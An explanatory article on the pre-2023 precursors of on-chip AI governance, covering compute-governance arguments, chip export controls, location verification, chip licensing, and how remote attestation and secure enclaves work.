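# Precursors of On-Chip AI Governance Before 2023

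## On-chip governance and the writing that came before it

On-chip governance is a proposal to build functions into AI chips that report, prove or limit how people use them. This would let a government, treaty partner or customer check on computing in a building they do not control. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, introduced the phrase in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. Other researchers use the terms "hardware-enabled mechanisms" or FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats these labels as overlapping. Detailed designs date from 2023, but most of the parts are older and come from largely separate fields: reports on whether AI companies keep their promises, machine-learning security, arms control, and the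 ordinary engineering of phones and graphics cards.

### Chips, training and keys

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do machine-learning arithmetic quickly, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or Google's TPU. "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run an AI system. People usually measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with decimal points. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ of these per second. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses that figure to calculate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took as much arithmetic as ten H100s could do in a year at full speed. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what 1,200 H100s could do in a hundred days.

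Training starts with a network of random numbers, called weights. The developer runs batches of data through the network and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce errors. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model. A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across hundreds or thousands of chips that work in step. Each chip in a large training run therefore holds part of the current weights.

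Most on-chip proposals rely on firmware, the low-level software that controls a device's basic operations, and on two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash. A company can therefore hand over a hash, keep the file secret, and later show that it has not altered the file. A device creates a digital signature by signing a message with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the message came from that device and that nobody changed it on the way. If somebody extracts the private key, nobody can trust the device's signatures.

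Shavit calls the two sides the prover and the verifier. The prover develops the AI system and wants to show that it follows the rules, and the verifier wants to know whether it does. They might be a company and its regulator, or two governments bound by a treaty. Shavit assumes the prover is willing to break the rules, but only if it can still appear compliant. A good chance of detection may be enough to deter such a prover, even where prevention is impossible.

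### Four jobs for a chip

The simplest task for on-chip governance is counting operations. If the law imposes duties above 10²⁵ FLOP and a company reports a run of half that size, the regulator has to take the company's word for it. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of checking them. A metered chip would keep a running total of its operations and sign it, and the regulator could add up the signed totals from every chip in the run. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters for FLOP, memory accesses and power draw. Ansari considers them a weak basis for enforcing rules against hostile parties, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and exposed them through firmware.

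A second use of on-chip mechanisms is to prove what a chip ran. A customer who pays a cloud service for a large model cannot see whether the provider has substituted a smaller, cheaper one. A chip could sign a hash of the model in its memory, and the customer could compare it with the hash of the model they paid for. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, extend the idea to regulators, who might want proof that a developer left a dataset out of training or ran a particular safety test, without seeing the data or the code.

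A server at a known location can limit how far away a chip could be by timing its reply to a message. The server sends a random challenge, which the chip signs and returns. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying its key to a closer machine. Several servers together can narrow the area down, though O'Gara and colleagues warn that congestion and indirect routing make the conversion from time to distance inexact.

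Location verification is the use closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 and still under consideration in November 2026, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips, and its strictest option would use signals of this sort. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could do this. Nvidia's industry association had called the same requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

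The last function is to stop unauthorised use. Under offline licensing, a chip runs at full capacity only while it holds a signed licence, which the chip itself checks. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a version in which each operation uses up a little of the licence, and the chip slows down or switches off when the licence is spent. A chip smuggled beyond the reach of the licensing authority would therefore become useless once its licence ran out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of separate licence-checking blocks across each chip, so that a thief would have to defeat every one without damaging the chip.

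The main reason to put governance mechanisms on the chip, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), is that they have direct access to the code and data. Other checks, such as monitoring a data centre's electricity bill or sending inspectors, infer from outside what the chips are doing, which leaves room for error and evasion. The same paper describes the security of on-chip mechanisms as a severe, unsolved problem, because the party with a motive to cheat usually has physical possession of the chip. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that those a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering and built-in enforcement, are the least mature.

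### *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) combined several of these parts in one document three years before Shavit. One of its examples is the cloud customer's worry about a cheaper model. Its 59 authors have affiliations that include OpenAI, Google, Intel, RAND, Mila and several universities. Five led the work: Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge research centres, and Jasmine Wang of Mila and McGill. According to a footnote, the other 54 do not necessarily endorse everything in the report.

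"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, with 35 participants from universities, company laboratories and civil society. The organisers set out to write about trust in AI development as a whole. During drafting, and especially after outside reviewers commented, they kept narrowing the subject until they felt competent to handle it. They settled on whether outsiders can check what AI developers say about themselves.

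More than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, none of them binding, and critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing". Brundage and colleagues drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the tests, laws and institutions behind it, whatever the manufacturer's publicity says. For AI, they proposed relying on verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements whose truth can be assessed using evidence and arguments. "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" comes close to being verifiable, while "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests", which developers also claim, is much too vague to test. They used "verification" more loosely than mathematicians do, to mean finding reasons to think a claim likely or unlikely, and seldom expected proof. They borrowed a structure from safety engineering, where the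 builders of nuclear plants and aircraft set out a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects them.

They also considered competition. A developer that cannot tell whether its rivals are cutting corners has a reason to do the same. Two states under an arms agreement face the same difficulty, and an appendix on arms control adds that hardware is, at least in principle, unusually governable.

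The report recommends ten mechanisms under three headings:

- *Institutions:* audits by third parties, exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker, bounties for finding bias and safety flaws, and the sharing of information about AI incidents.
- *Software:* audit trails, research into interpretability (how a model arrives at its outputs), and machine learning that protects private data.
- *Hardware:* security features for AI chips, precise measurement of the compute behind a project, and public money to give academics more compute.

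Only the security features, among the hardware recommendations, would change the chip itself. The measurement recommendation was for a laboratory to record its own computing use in great detail, and the academic funding was meant to let outsiders re-run companies' experiments. None of the ten recommendations covers location checks or licences. Brundage and colleagues noted that narrow claims are easier to verify than the broad ones people care about. The same limit applies to chips, since a signed count can show how much arithmetic a company did but not whether the resulting model is safe.

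### The main texts, 2013 to 2022

- **May 2013.** Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns for limits on military robots. Sauer (2013), in *ICRAC Working Paper Series launched*, introduced it as containing a first sketch of technical measures to verify human control over the use of force.
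- **February 2018.** *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report with Brundage as first author, raised the idea of AI hardware that would stop anyone copying a trained model off a chip without first deleting the original. It also mentioned access restrictions and audits at the level of the hardware.
- **March 2018.** Tim Hwang published *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), on how chips shape what AI does to society. Hwang complained that policy papers of the time treated hardware only as something to make faster.
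- **April 2020.** Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Hwang had been at the 2019 workshop.
- **2021.** Hengrui Jia and colleagues presented *Proof-of-Learning*, a way for a developer to show that it really trained a model, using saved copies of the weights from along the way.
- **2021.** Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* looked at mechanisms for checking compliance with arms control on AI.
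- **November 2022.** Paul Scharre, another author of the 2020 report, and Megan Lamberth posted *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, which stressed how much any such agreement would depend on verification.

### Three kinds of precursor

Some of these works are precursors in the sense that later authors cite them. Shavit describes part of the 2023 design as "heavily inspired by" the research on proof-of-learning, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, credits Hwang as among the first to draw attention to compute. But a citation does not always show that an author drew on the earlier work's ideas about chips. Shavit cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* for the dangers of misuse and does not mention its passage on secure chips, which is much closer to Shavit's subject.

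Other works reached a similar idea separately. Shavit does not cite Gubrud and Altmann, who wrote about weapons a decade earlier. But they listed the difficulty of telling prohibited activities from permitted ones, and Shavit starts from the same problem, since a data centre training a harmful model looks just like one training a useful model. People facing that problem may well arrive at similar remedies without having read each other's work.

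The 2020 report's influence on Shavit is harder to judge. Shavit does not cite it, but the acknowledgements thank Brundage and Avin for their advice, along with Cullen O'Keefe, Helen Toner and Jade Leung, all of whom co-wrote the report. Brundage and Sastry, who both worked on the 2020 report, later co-wrote the 2024 paper. In a field this small, ideas probably spread through conversation as much as through citations, so the missing citation is only weak evidence that Shavit developed the ideas independently.

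The remaining kind of precursor is engineering that companies developed for commercial reasons and governance researchers later borrowed. Apple's iPhones install only approved applications. Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Shavit cites the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia had put into some of its graphics cards when explaining how a chip could accept only firmware with the right signature. CNAS argued from such cases that much of what on-chip governance needs is already in chips on sale, but added that companies did not usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. CNAS also names a less favourable precedent, the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door for government officials.

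### Why 2023 is the dividing line

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce imposed broad restrictions on exports of AI chips to China. These were hard to enforce because once a chip had left the country, neither the exporter nor the department had a reliable way of knowing who held it. CNAS describes one case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

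Earlier work mostly listed possibilities. The 2020 report said it was "unclear what hardware-based verification efforts might look like" for AI arms control. Shavit's March 2023 paper, which cites the export restrictions as part of its motivation, proposed a system detailed enough to criticise. It combined on-chip logging, data-centre records and supply-chain tracking, and calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year. In October 2023 the Commerce Department, while tightening its export rules, asked for proposals for "hardware-based technical solutions" that could limit the training of large models, and raised the possibility of exempting chips that had them. That month a presidential order, since revoked, also required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

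The boundary between on-chip governance and its precursors is a little blurred, since Scharre and Lamberth's paper appeared a month after the export rules. But from 2023 a government was asking for on-chip mechanisms, and people were estimating how long they would take to build. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that the work would take the leading chip firms 18 months to four years.

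## The case for governing AI through computing hardware, 2018 to 2022

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers worked out most of the argument that governments worried about AI should care about chips, before anyone had designed a chip that could report on its owner. They were mainly thinking of controls outside the chip, such as export licences, inspections of data centres and rules for cloud companies.

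The case for governing hardware started from the ingredients of an AI system. In 2020, Ben Buchanan of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, listed these as data, algorithms and computing power. Data, algorithms and trained weights are information that can be copied at almost no cost, so a government that seizes one copy does little about the rest. In the arms control appendix to their 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues added that this ease of copying makes code, data and models a poor measure of what an organisation can do.

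Chips are hard to spread because somebody has to manufacture each one, ship it and supply it with power. Each chip can also do only a limited number of operations per second. Sastry, Heim and their co-authors (2024) later summarized the argument by calling compute detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building with heavy power and cooling. Ten thousand H100s, at up to 700 watts each, can draw seven megawatts, not counting other equipment on the site. Compute is excludable because a seller can refuse a buyer, and while one company is using a chip nobody else can. It is quantifiable because an inspector who knows how many chips a company has, and how fast they are, can calculate the most arithmetic it could have done. A thousand chips, each running at 10¹⁵ operations per second, can do at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴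 operations in a month, whatever program they run.

A fourth consideration is that very few companies make these chips, which gives a government a small number of firms to deal with.

All of this concerns how easily a government could control chips. A government could control AI that way only if the dangerous systems also need a lot of chips, which depends on how the technology develops. Most of the objections challenge this assumption.

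### A few makers

Tim Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, described the industry in detail in 2018. The market shares that he collected for *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* show how concentrated it already was:

| Business | Largest firm | Next largest |
|---|---|---|
| Designing GPUs (third quarter of 2017) | Nvidia, 72.8% | AMD, the remainder |
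| Designing FPGAs, chips that the buyer can reconfigure (2016) | Xilinx, 53% | Altera, owned by Intel, 36% |
| Manufacturing chips for other companies (2016) | TSMC, 59% | GlobalFoundries, 11% |

Nvidia designs its chips but pays others, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. One advanced factory can cost up to $20 billion, which keeps newcomers out. American companies made half of the world's semiconductor sales in 2016, but about three-quarters of advanced manufacturing capacity was in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and China. The US government could therefore regulate the designers directly but had less direct authority over the factories.

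Hwang concluded that hardware was more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor and less able to escape regulation. He expected governments to use the tools they already had, mainly export controls and subsidies for domestic industry. The United States already required licences to export computers above certain performance levels to some countries. Hwang also described a programme that shows how a government can lose its influence over a factory. In 2004 the Defense Department and the National Security Agency set up the Trusted Foundry Program to guarantee a supply of trustworthy chips. In practice they relied on IBM, the only American supplier able to make the most advanced ones. IBM was losing money on its factories and in 2014 agreed to pay GlobalFoundries, which the emirate of Abu Dhabi owned, $1.5 billion to take them. In 2015 government auditors found no near-term alternative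 to what IBM had provided.

In their appendix, Brundage and colleagues also considered manufacturing as a possible bottleneck for lethal autonomous weapons, since robots, like chips, depend on physical parts that inspectors could in principle track. They called the discussion exploratory and warned of "major practical challenges".

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) described how the United States had cut off the Chinese telecoms company Huawei from advanced 5G chips in 2020. TSMC made those chips in Taiwan using American equipment, and the United States restricted the use of that equipment. Scharre and Lamberth thought similar measures could control AI chips, as long as only a few firms could make them. In October 2022, the month the paper is dated, the United States put this approach into practice by restricting exports of both chips and the equipment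 used to make them.

A country cut off from foreign chips may put more effort into making its own. Markus Anderljung had raised this risk more than a year before the rule in *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier 2021), a list of project ideas for researchers. Researchers at CSET had argued that the United States and its allies should preserve and use China's dependence on imported chips. Anderljung wanted them to use it sparingly. He thought most of its value lay in mutual dependence, which makes conflict more damaging to both sides, and in the chance to see where advanced chips went. He expected American policymakers to find restraint very difficult, though he noted that the United States had allowed some supercomputer exports to the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

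Scharre and Lamberth saw the same trade-off. Controls on the right equipment could keep chip production concentrated and so make AI easier to control later, but poorly designed controls could spread production faster. It is difficult to say how much of China's effort to build up its chip industry is a response to controls, because that effort was already under way. Hwang reported a 2014 Chinese plan, backed by $100 billion to $150 billion, to lead the industry by 2030.

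So far the controls seem to have held China's output down more than they have sped it up. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a small fraction of Nvidia's output. But the objection is about the long run, and it matters more for on-chip mechanisms than for ordinary export controls. A Chinese factory has no reason to build an American meter or licence check into its chips, so the mechanism cannot reach any chip it sells.

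### Many chips in one place

Sales controls cover chips before they reach their owners. After that, a government can look for the large data centres where companies use them. Hwang argued for concentrating on training because it needed so much computing and energy that he expected it to stay in a small number of central facilities, belonging to organisations that could afford to build or rent them. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less computing, and specialised low-power chips were making it possible on phones, cameras and cars.

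This matters for governance because a trained model can spread. Hwang pointed out that people who wanted to misuse AI could run it on their own devices instead of a cloud service, where the provider might notice and stop them. If a manufacturer built a model into a chip's circuits, correcting a fault in the model would mean replacing the chip. He expected both trends to push regulators to focus on the companies that create models, before the models spread.

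Brundage and colleagues named on-site inspections and export controls as tools from other fields that might work for computing hardware, but did not specify what inspectors would check. Lennart Heim, who later became one of the main writers on the subject, explained more fully why hardware could be inspected. In *Compute governance and conclusions*, an October 2021 essay, he noted that leading supercomputers fill halls the size of football fields and use enormous amounts of electricity and cooling water. A few cloud companies own much of the hardware, and Google's TPUs were available only for rent. Heim also thought there was more agreement about what to do with compute than about other parts of AI governance. The shared aim was to keep it from less cautious developers, though he did not claim any agreement on how. In a footnote, he guessed that governments would tighten export controls on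 AI hardware, which happened a year later, and might legally class it as a weapon within decades.

Training does not strictly have to happen in one building, however. In the appendix to his series *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim asked whether developers could split a run across several data centres, and how fast the connections between them would need to be. Splitting a run is difficult because chips training a model together have to exchange their adjustments to the weights, usually after every batch of data. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so at two bytes each, one full set of adjustments comes to 350 gigabytes and would take about 47 minutes to send at one gigabit per second. With an exchange after each of many thousands of batches, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

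Engineers have since reduced the waiting by letting each site work alone for longer and compressing the data it sends. In late 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines across three continents. It followed in May 2025 with a model of 32 billion weights, though that run only refined a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained. These models are small by the standards of the leading laboratories, but they show that a developer could divide a moderately sized training run between sites too small to attract attention.

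This weakens inspection of data centres much more than it weakens control over the chips, because the 2024 run used Nvidia H100s, up to 112 at once. A count kept inside each chip would be the same wherever the chip was, although somebody would still have to collect the counts and work out which chips had been used together. On-chip mechanisms therefore have an advantage here over electricity bills and satellite photographs, even if nobody between 2018 and 2022 argued for them for that reason.

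A more serious problem would arise if developers could do without AI chips altogether. According to the summary in Heim's reading list, also called *Transformative AI and Compute*, Saif Khan of CSET found in 2020 that AI chips do machine-learning work ten to a thousand times faster than ordinary processors. A thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, or twenty years of progress if chips double in power every two years. Export controls on AI chips depend on this gap, because ordinary processors are in every office and widely sold second-hand.

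In 2019 researchers at Rice University published SLIDE, a method that challenged the assumption that training AI requires specialized chips. AI chips are fast because they do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, including many that hardly affect the result. In some networks, only a small fraction of the units (the simple calculators that make up the network) respond to any one input. SLIDE groups the units in advance with a hash that tends to give similar items the same label, then looks up the units likely to respond to each input and calculates only those. This takes fewer calculations but more lookups, which suits an ordinary processor. On one task, a 44-core processor using SLIDE trained a network 3.5 times faster than an Nvidia V100, a leading AI chip of the time, and later work with Intel raised this to as much as seven times.

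SLIDE's result would have undone most of the case for controlling AI chips if it had carried over to all models. But the method depends on few units responding, which is not true of every network, and nobody had shown that it would work on very large systems. The machine with the ordinary processor was also no cheaper than the one with the AI chip. Other researchers did not widely adopt SLIDE, and the companies training the largest models kept buying AI chips.

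### More from the same chips

Hwang ended his paper by warning that hardware might not remain useful for governance, because developers might come to need fewer AI chips. He pointed to research on one-shot learning, where a model learns from very few examples, and transfer learning, where it applies knowledge from one subject to another. Either might reduce the computing needed. He added that controls could themselves cause this, because people who cannot rely on getting chips have more reason to learn to manage without them.

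He also described developments in the other direction. A company without enough data on, say, farm machinery could train a robot in a simulated field, and a program could learn a game by playing against itself. Both methods use computing power in place of data. On balance, he expected large amounts of computing to remain necessary. Scharre and Lamberth were less sure. They noted that the cost of reaching a given result was falling, which might make powerful systems available to many more people, and they questioned how long laboratories could keep increasing their spending.

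Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown offered a way to reconcile these positions in 2023. As Heim summarises it, greater efficiency lets more people reproduce what the leaders have already done, but it also lets the leaders do more with their larger stock of chips. If efficiency doubles, a company with 1,000 chips can do what used to take 2,000, while a company with 100,000 can do what used to take 200,000. Large developers will therefore usually find a dangerous ability first, and controls on compute give society some time before others can copy it, though they do not prevent it from spreading.

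In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and reported that it trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, not counting its earlier research and trial runs. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with the October 2022 rule.

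At 700 watts each, 2,048 chips draw about 1.4 megawatts, which makes them much harder to detect from outside than the ten thousand chips mentioned earlier. The run is therefore evidence against the idea that a government can always spot important training by its size. It is weaker evidence against sales controls, because DeepSeek bought chips that the rule allowed, and the Commerce Department closed that gap a year later. If the H800s had contained meters, the meters would have recorded the run, though a regulator interested only in very large runs might have ignored the total.

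A count of training operations also leaves out improvements made after the original training run. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that some of these improvements, such as giving a model tools or training it further on a narrow subject, helped as much as a twentyfold increase in the original computing would have. This further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

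### Rented computing

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which gives a government another place to intervene. In his part of the list, Anderljung compared cloud companies with chip manufacturers as partners for a regulator. Cloud companies can see more of what their customers are doing and can cut off their access. But the organisations using the most compute often own their hardware, so rules for the cloud would not cover them. Manufacturers supply those organisations too, and there are fewer manufacturers to regulate.

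Anderljung suggested that cloud companies should check who their customers are, as banks do, and perhaps limit how much compute any one customer could use. He also described an unpublished idea of Shahar Avin, a lead author of the 2020 report. Under Avin's scheme, the more compute an organisation had, the more rules it would face. Organisations with a lot of compute would have to report what they used it for, false reports would be illegal, and a regulator would make spot checks.

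Anderljung and Carlier pointed out that companies could get around export controls by renting chips through the cloud. US rules under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries about sensitive technology, covered the sale of some advanced chips but not their rental. Anderljung suggested that countries might interpret the rules to include rental, but he worried that relying on export controls would tie the subject to national security and make global agreement harder.

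Customers can also switch providers. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, which went offline for about a month and then returned with another provider. Anderljung took this as a reason for international coordination. The example probably overstates how easily an AI developer could do the same, since few companies can supply thousands of AI chips at short notice, which makes a large training run much harder to move than a social network.

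Closer monitoring would have drawbacks for people doing nothing wrong. Anderljung mentioned privacy and the risks of slowing AI in the countries with the strictest rules and turning cloud companies against later regulation. Sastry, Heim and their co-authors, writing after governments had begun to act, also warned about economic harm and the concentration of power, and proposed safeguards. On-chip mechanisms would not avoid these problems, since whoever held the keys to a licensing system would have considerable power over everyone who used the chips.

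Under Avin's spot checks, an inspector could ask a company what it had run, but the list did not explain how to test the answer. Shavit's on-chip logging was an attempt to solve this problem.

### The chip itself

Hwang came closest to on-chip governance when he suggested that regulations and industry standards might favour particular ways of delivering machine learning. He gave the example of privacy, since a phone with a chip that can sort its owner's photographs doesn't need to send them elsewhere. A standard of this kind would affect which chips companies built, but the chips would not monitor or limit anybody.

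Brundage and colleagues included both parts of the idea in one document, with the security features in the main text and the case for governing hardware in the appendix. In the appendix, they asked how the special properties of hardware might help verify an arms agreement, but they did not suggest those security features as an answer. The properties they listed, such as a chip's speed and materials, could all be observed from outside the chip.

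The nearest thing to an on-chip mechanism in Anderljung and Carlier's list concerns biology. Toby Shevlane contributed a project on laboratories that make DNA to order, some of which screen requests for dangerous sequences. He also mentioned proposals for DNA-printing machines with built-in "locks" on what they could print. Shevlane asked what AI developers could learn from such systems, and he extended the comparison to cloud computing. The list does not include the question of whether an AI chip could have a lock too, though Anderljung did ask more generally what sorts of monitoring and restriction were technically feasible.

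Heim raised the idea of controls built into hardware only in passing. His October 2021 essay argued for governing compute but proposed no function inside the hardware. The appendix to the series contains a long list of questions he had noted down while working, which he warned was "not a research agenda or anything close to it". Under the heading of AI safety, he asked whether people could limit access to harmful AI systems by controlling hardware, perhaps by turning it off remotely or building in a way for it to destroy itself. He also wondered about flaws such as Spectre and Meltdown, which let one program read another's data on ordinary processors. Somebody might use such flaws to take over a rival's computers or make them unusable.

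These are ideas for stopping a chip or, in the case of the security flaws, attacking one. Heim did not suggest in that list that a chip might count its operations or prove what it had run. He gave no design for a remote switch and did not mark the question among those he considered most important. By 2023 he was giving talks on "hardware-enabled mechanisms" as a way to give assurances about how people use chips. His 2021 questions are evidence that the idea of a remote off-switch existed before the October 2022 rule, but not that anyone had worked on it.

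Scharre and Lamberth came closest to proposing a check built into hardware, although they were writing about weapons. If only software separates a legal weapon from a banned one, a state can change the software as soon as the inspectors leave. They suggested that technical advances might solve this through continuous monitoring or by "embedding functionality into hardware", where an update could not alter it. They took the hardware idea from Matthew Mittelsteadt's work on verification. About a page later they discussed AI chips, but only who could obtain them and whether others could track them.

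## Secure enclaves and remote attestation

Scharre and Lamberth worried that a state could change a weapon's software as soon as the inspectors left. Data centres have the same problem. If a chip signs a report that it has done 10²⁴ operations, the signature shows which chip sent the report but not whether the count is correct, because the owner may have replaced the counting program with one that always gives a low number. Remote attestation addresses this by having the chip sign a statement about the software it is running, which somebody elsewhere checks before relying on the chip's other reports.

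The computer industry developed remote attestation for PCs and servers. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues recommended adapting it for AI chips, along with secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a processor that protect code and data from the rest of the machine.

### Checking a machine's software from a distance

Attestation begins with a root of trust, the component that must be trustworthy for any later check to be reliable. On a typical computer, this is a small circuit that holds a secret key, together with the first piece of start-up code, which the owner cannot change.

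Computers start in stages. A small program in permanent memory loads a larger one, which loads the operating system, which loads the applications. With attestation, each program hashes the next one before running it and passes the hash, called a measurement, to the root of trust.

The root of trust keeps a running value in a register that software cannot overwrite. Whenever a new measurement arrives, the circuit updates the register:

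new value = hash(old value, measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every program in the chain and on the order in which they loaded. If an intruder alters the operating system, the program that loads it hashes the altered version and sends the result to the register before that version runs. The intruder's code can add further measurements, but it cannot restore the register to the value it should have had, because nobody knows how to choose an input that produces a given hash. Only a restart clears the register, and then the measuring begins again.

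To check the machine, the verifier sends it a random number. The root of trust signs that number together with the value in the register and returns the signed pair. Without the random number, the owner could record a good reply, change the software, and send the recording in response to later checks. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the register value with a reference value, the one the approved software would produce. If the publisher has released the source code, the verifier can build the software and compute the reference value independently.

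The verifier also has to know that the key belongs to a real chip and not to a program imitating one. According to *Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, the manufacturer issues a certificate for each key, stating that only the trusted hardware has the key and that the hardware uses it only for attestation.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published a general description of remote attestation in January 2023. Its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* separates the "verifier", which judges the evidence from a machine, from the "relying party", which decides how to act on the result. For example, a bank acting as the relying party might refuse to deal with a computer unless a verifier has found it to be in a good state. This separation could be useful under a treaty because a technical body could keep the reference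 values and judge the evidence while governments decided how to respond.

A correct register value shows that the machine loaded the approved software. If that software has a flaw, an attacker could still take control after it loads without changing the register. An incorrect value may only mean that somebody has installed an update. Brundage and colleagues also mention using attestation to certify how long a computation took. The verifier can compare this with the expected time, since hidden extra work would make the computation slower.

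### From trusted platform modules to enclaves

The first widely available root of trust for ordinary computers was the trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that usually sits on the main circuit board. AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Group in 2003 to set standards for such hardware, and computers with TPMs appeared the same year. A common use is disk encryption. The TPM releases the disk's key only if its record of the startup software matches the expected value, so a thief who starts a stolen laptop with different software cannot read the files. CNAS notes that many video games use TPMs to prevent cheating, and Windows 11 requires one.

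In 2004, Sailer, Zhang and colleagues at IBM extended the measurements to everything that a Linux computer runs. In *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, the operating system hashes each program before running it and adds the hash to a list, while the TPM keeps a running value computed from the hashes. A remote verifier requests the list and the signed value, then recalculates the value from the list. If the owner has removed an entry, the two values will not match. The verifier can then look up each entry to see whether it is a known program.

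This gives a very complete account of the machine, which also makes it awkward to use. An ordinary computer runs hundreds of programs, each with many versions. The verifier needs a reference value for all of them, and a flaw in one may undermine the rest.

A system's "trusted computing base" is everything that has to work correctly for the system to be secure. Costan and Devadas describe how successive designs made it smaller. The original TPM attested to all the software on a computer. Intel's TXT, which came next, attested to the code inside one virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one. Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which Intel added to its processors in 2015, attested only to an enclave, a container for private data and the code that works on it.

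An SGX processor reserves part of the computer's memory for enclaves and blocks every attempt to read it from outside, even by the operating system. If an enclave needs more room than the reserved memory has, the operating system can move some of its contents into ordinary memory, but the processor encrypts them first. When they come back, the processor checks that nobody has altered them or substituted an older copy.

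The operating system loads the enclave's starting code, so that code cannot contain secrets. The processor hashes the code as it loads, then blocks further loading of this kind. The verifier sends secrets only after attestation, encrypted with a key that it and the enclave agree on in public. To agree on the key, the verifier picks a secret number *a* and sends g^a, where g is a public number and the arithmetic makes it impractical to work back to *a*. The enclave picks its own secret number *b* and returns g^b, with a signature covering g^a, g^b and the hash of its code. Both can now calculate the key, g^(ab), which nobody else can. Because the signature covers both numbers, an attacker cannot substitute a different g^b, and an old signature is not valid for a new g^a.

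Costan and Devadas give the example of a cloud service that processes medical images. The hospital uploads encrypted images, checks the enclave, and sends it the key. The enclave decrypts each image, processes it, and encrypts the result, so the cloud company running the computer can't see the patients' scans.

The same arrangement could let a regulator test an AI model without seeing it. The regulator and the developer would agree on a testing program and both check its hash. The developer would then send the enclave an encrypted copy of the model, the regulator would send the test questions, and the enclave would release only the score. O'Gara and colleagues list such evaluations, in which auditors never have direct access to the weights, as a use of on-chip mechanisms.

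An enclave can keep the model and the questions secret, but the two sides still have to agree on the code. *Citadel* (2021), a paper on training models jointly with other organisations' private data, points out that everyone who contributes data has to inspect the training program, because it might copy their data elsewhere. A testing program is probably not very sensitive, but a company's training program often is, so a regulator who wanted proof of how a developer trained a model might have to read code the developer considers a trade secret.

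### What an enclave assumes

All these protections depend on the manufacturer. Hynes, Cheng and Song (2018), in *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data*, note that the root of trust in SGX consists of Intel, its private key and the keys it gives to each processor, and they call trusting Intel "a strong assumption". If Intel certified a key that was not inside a processor, whoever held the key could attest to anything, and a verifier could not detect this. Costan and Devadas also objected that SGX required Intel's approval for every enclave. Their objection is part of a longer dispute over who controls trusted hardware.

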